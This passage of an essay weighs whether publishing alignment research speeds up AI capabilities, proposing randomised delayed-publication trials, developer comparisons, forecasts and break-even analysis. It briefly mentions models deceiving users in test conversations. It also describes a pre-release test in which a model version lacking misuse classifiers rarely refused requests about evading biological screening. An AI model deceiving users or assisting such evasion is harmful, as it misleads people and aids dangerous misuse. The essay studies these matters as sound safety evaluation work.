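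Access to research may still make a difference. Davis and colleagues think most of the extra readers don't write papers, because active researchers tend to work at institutions that already subscribe. The people most likely to cite the articles therefore had access in both groups. *Preserving the Open Access Benefits* adds that the results of such an old trial in a single field may not apply today.

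In a trial reported in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017), doctoral students wrote 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover. The researchers uploaded a random half in January 2015, withheld the rest completely, and compared the wording of later journal articles with both sets. Uploading an article changed about one in 300 of the meaningful words in related journal articles. Counting citations would not have detected this effect, because only about 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia.

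The effect was largest in the least influential journals and close to zero in the most influential ones. If AI followed a similar pattern, a published finding could spread widely without reaching the most capable models. Thompson and Hanley also tested 45 econometrics articles, but the chemistry pages had more than thirty times as many views, and the econometrics trial was too weak to show whether there was an effect.

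### A trial of delayed publication

A similar trial could estimate how much publishing alignment findings helps capabilities research. Several safety organisations would use a lottery to choose half of their findings to publish immediately and publish the other half after 12 months. They would run the lottery separately for each type of finding, such as basic discoveries and detection methods, so that both groups contain a similar mixture.

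The main outcome is uptake by capabilities researchers during those 12 months. Assessors who don't know about the lottery read new papers and public code, and count how many use each finding, whether or not they cite it. They also count uses in safety research, because otherwise the trial would measure only the harm from publishing.

The number of findings needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

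Here δ is the difference in log uptake that the trial should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of log uptake. The values 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Nobody has measured σ for alignment findings, so this illustration uses 0.7, the value Davis and colleagues used for citations in physiology. If immediate publication raises uptake by 50%, δ is ln(1.5), or 0.405, and each group needs 47 findings.

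Some delayed findings will leak through talks, job changes or shared drafts. If 30% of them leak and capabilities researchers use those as if they were public, the measured effect will be only 70% of the true δ. The trial will then need about twice as many findings, because n is inversely proportional to the square of δ.

| True increase in uptake | Findings per group, no leaks | Findings per group, 30% leak | Increase the trial would report with leaks |
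|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 232 | 473 | 14% |
| 50% | 47 | 96 | 33% |
| 100% | 17 | 33 | 62% |

Leaks make publishing look safer than it is, much as patients who switch treatments can make an inferior drug pass a non-inferiority trial. A larger trial would give a more precise estimate but wouldn't remove this bias. If the investigators know how many findings leaked, they can correct the estimate by dividing the observed difference in logarithms by 0.7.

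The investigators should not correct for independent discovery. A company that works out a delayed finding by itself would have done so without the agenda too, so its use of the finding belongs in the do-nothing baseline. Counting that use as a leak would exaggerate the harm from publishing. Leaks and independent discoveries look alike from outside the company, so the investigators would have to ask who learned what from whom.

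These sample sizes are probably too low. Most findings would have no uptake and a few would have a great deal, which makes σ larger, and doubling σ quadruples n. One finding can also reveal another from the same project, so it would be better to run the lottery on whole projects. With five findings per project and a correlation of 0.1 between them, that would raise the required sample from 96 findings per group to 134.

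The trial also leaves out the findings that matter most, because no responsible organisation would withhold the fix for an urgent danger for a year, or choose by lottery whether to publish something it thought was dangerous. The researchers do the work in both groups, so the trial compares publishing now with publishing later, rather than the agenda with doing nothing. Its result would still need to be converted from uptake into months, and it would miss anything that companies used in secret.

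### Comparing developers and tracing influence

Developers choose which methods to adopt, but an evaluator can compare how much adopters' models and other developers' models change over the same period. Suppose adopters' models deceive users in 10% of test conversations before adoption and 4% afterwards, while other developers' models go from 12% to 9%. The estimated effect is a reduction of 3 percentage points, the adopters' 6-point improvement minus the others' 3-point improvement. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful if the more careful developers adopt first.

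*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) used a comparison of this kind to study the effects of Meta's open release of its LLaMA model. After the release, language-model researchers became significantly more active on the code-sharing site GitHub. This suggests that openness can speed up research, though Habibi writes only of "potential effects". Excitement about ChatGPT, which had come out less than three months before LLaMA, could have caused a similar increase.

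There are also very few leading developers. If three out of six adopt a method, there are 20 ways to choose the three. Even a result in which every adopter improves more than every non-adopter would occur by chance one time in 20.

Tracing works for much smaller effects, because it follows individual ideas and people, as with the path from induction heads to H3. To trace a whole agenda, an evaluator would first need a list of its papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 216 keywords and used a language model to check the matches, which left 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics. It excluded preprints, and a similar list would also miss everything that alignment researchers publish only on forums and company blogs.

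Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship because they considered citations too noisy. Co-authorship would also help an evaluator follow staff from safety teams into capabilities teams. But these records show only where an idea or a person went, not what would have happened otherwise. Missing citations are also weak evidence that a work had no influence, since Wikipedia influenced chemists who never cited it.

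### Asking about release decisions

Some of the most important effects of safety research occur when a company decides whether to release a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case where test results changed a model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, received early access on October 26. In one version, OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse, and the model itself rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and released the model on November 17.

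This counts in favour of the testing, but it is hard to say how much. The versions with full production safeguards had refused the task all along, so the fix would matter mainly if those safeguards failed. We also can't tell from the dates whether OpenAI would have noticed the weakness without SecureBio, or whether a good final report made the company more willing to release the model.

Only the developer can answer those questions, and it has an interest in saying that it takes safety seriously. It would be better for the developer to write down, before the tests begin, what it would do after a good result, after a bad one, and with no test. An auditor could later compare these plans with what it did. If all three plans are the same, the test is unlikely to affect the release. If the developer would hold the model back without a test but release it after a good result, a mistaken good result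 could do harm.

Specific questions like these are also likely to be more useful than general ones. The interviewer in *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts about promising research and often added, "could this speed up the development of AI capabilities?" Many objected to this way of thinking because any useful safety research could in principle speed up capabilities.

### Forecasts, and how well experts judge research

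Forecasters could estimate the probability that a capabilities paper will use a given finding within a year if the researchers who made the finding publish it now, and the probability if they wait. Only one forecast can be scored, because the researchers will do only one of the two. It helps to decide by lottery whether they publish now or wait. Otherwise they might publish the findings they consider harmless, and forecasters could be accurate just by guessing what the researchers thought.

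The closest existing test, *TastyBench*, had AI models predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, and the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure, which they had chosen because it should reflect how much a paper accelerated its field. For an alignment agenda, acceleration is closer to t than to B, so a very high score might be a reason to worry about a paper.

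A catastrophe would come too late to be useful for scoring forecasts of N, so funders often rely on experts' opinions of proposals instead. TASTE is the best available evidence on how consistent those opinions are. Baig and colleagues asked ten safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by an AI model, and built the benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals. The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would do so in 77%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% most of the time.

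The 77% applies only to unusually clear cases. A pair of proposals qualified only if a researcher felt strongly confident after discussing them with a colleague and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely better than chance. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' announcement calculates that each proposal got about ten minutes of attention and doubts that this is enough for a considered view.

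Some of the disagreement came from mistakes that more time could fix, such as misreading a proposal (17%). More came from different expectations about how AI will behave or how well a technique will work (23%), and those expectations also determine an agenda's sign.

Even perfect agreement would not establish the sign, since the preferred proposal in a pair could still do harm. TASTE's scores don't establish it either. A 1 means a typical idea from a language model and a 5 means one worthy of an experienced researcher, so a brilliant proposal for something harmful could score 5.

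To get evidence about the sign, Baig and colleagues would have to include doing nothing as an option in each comparison. An expert who ranked a proposal below that option would be saying that the proposal does harm. Suppose experts were right 77% of the time about this question too, and a funder started out 55% confident that an agenda does good. One favourable opinion would raise the funder's confidence to 80%, and two independent ones would raise it to 93%. But experts who trained together and read the same forums are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second opinion would raise it by less.

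### Finding the tipping point

These studies would still leave some terms unknown, but an evaluator may be able to show that those terms don't change the sign. The evaluator can calculate a break-even value for each one, as for h, and then ask whether anyone could reasonably believe a value that would change the sign.

Studies that find no effect are useful here if the evaluator uses the upper end of the interval instead of the average. Davis and colleagues' trial makes it unlikely that free access raised citations by more than 10%. *If I tweet will you cite later?*, a trial of promoting papers on social media, also found no significant effect on citations for its 121 papers without open access. But the interval ran from an 18% fall to a 45% rise, so promotion might still have had a large effect. A trial of delayed publication with an interval that wide should not reassure anyone about t.

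Suppose studies of a hypothetical agenda put B between 0.010 and 0.026 percentage points and t between zero and 0.05 months, but nobody can measure H. For a given positive h, the net effect before subtracting H is lowest when B is 0.010 and t is 0.05, and highest when B is 0.026 and t is zero. The agenda does good if H is below the lowest value and harm if H is above the highest. The table uses the three values of h from the earlier break-even comparison.

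| h (points per month) | Does good if H is below | Does harm if H is above |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 (delay leads to a worse catch-up) | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| 0.083 (McAleese's guess) | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| 0.42 (Soares's model, AGI in 20 to 40 years) | −0.011 | 0.026 |

In the last row, the agenda is certain to do net good only if its other effects add at least 0.011 points of benefit. In the middle row, it can do a little harm in other ways and still do net good.

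The evaluator can judge whether an H of 0.006 points is credible by converting it into the probability of a specific event. In an earlier example, false confidence led a developer to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, which added 25 points of risk. A 1 in 4,200 chance of causing that decision adds 0.006 points of expected risk, and a 1 in 1,000 chance adds about 0.025. Nobody can tell those probabilities apart by intuition. The agenda might also prevent such a decision by showing a developer that its system is dangerous, so the evaluator needs to estimate the difference between the two chances. For this agenda, asking developers about their release decisions would probably help more in establishing the sign than running another benchmark.

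An agenda with a much larger safety gain is easier to judge. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Big Picture AI Safety* that research which contributes "hugely" to understanding and controlling AI is worth doing even if it speeds up progress. If B is 0.5 points and other harms are negligible, the agenda does good even at an h of 0.42, as long as it brings dangerous capabilities forward by less than 1.2 months. With a B of 0.018, the limit is just over a day. Cotra's argument may well be right about the best agendas, but a researcher who relies on it has to show that the safety gain is that large.
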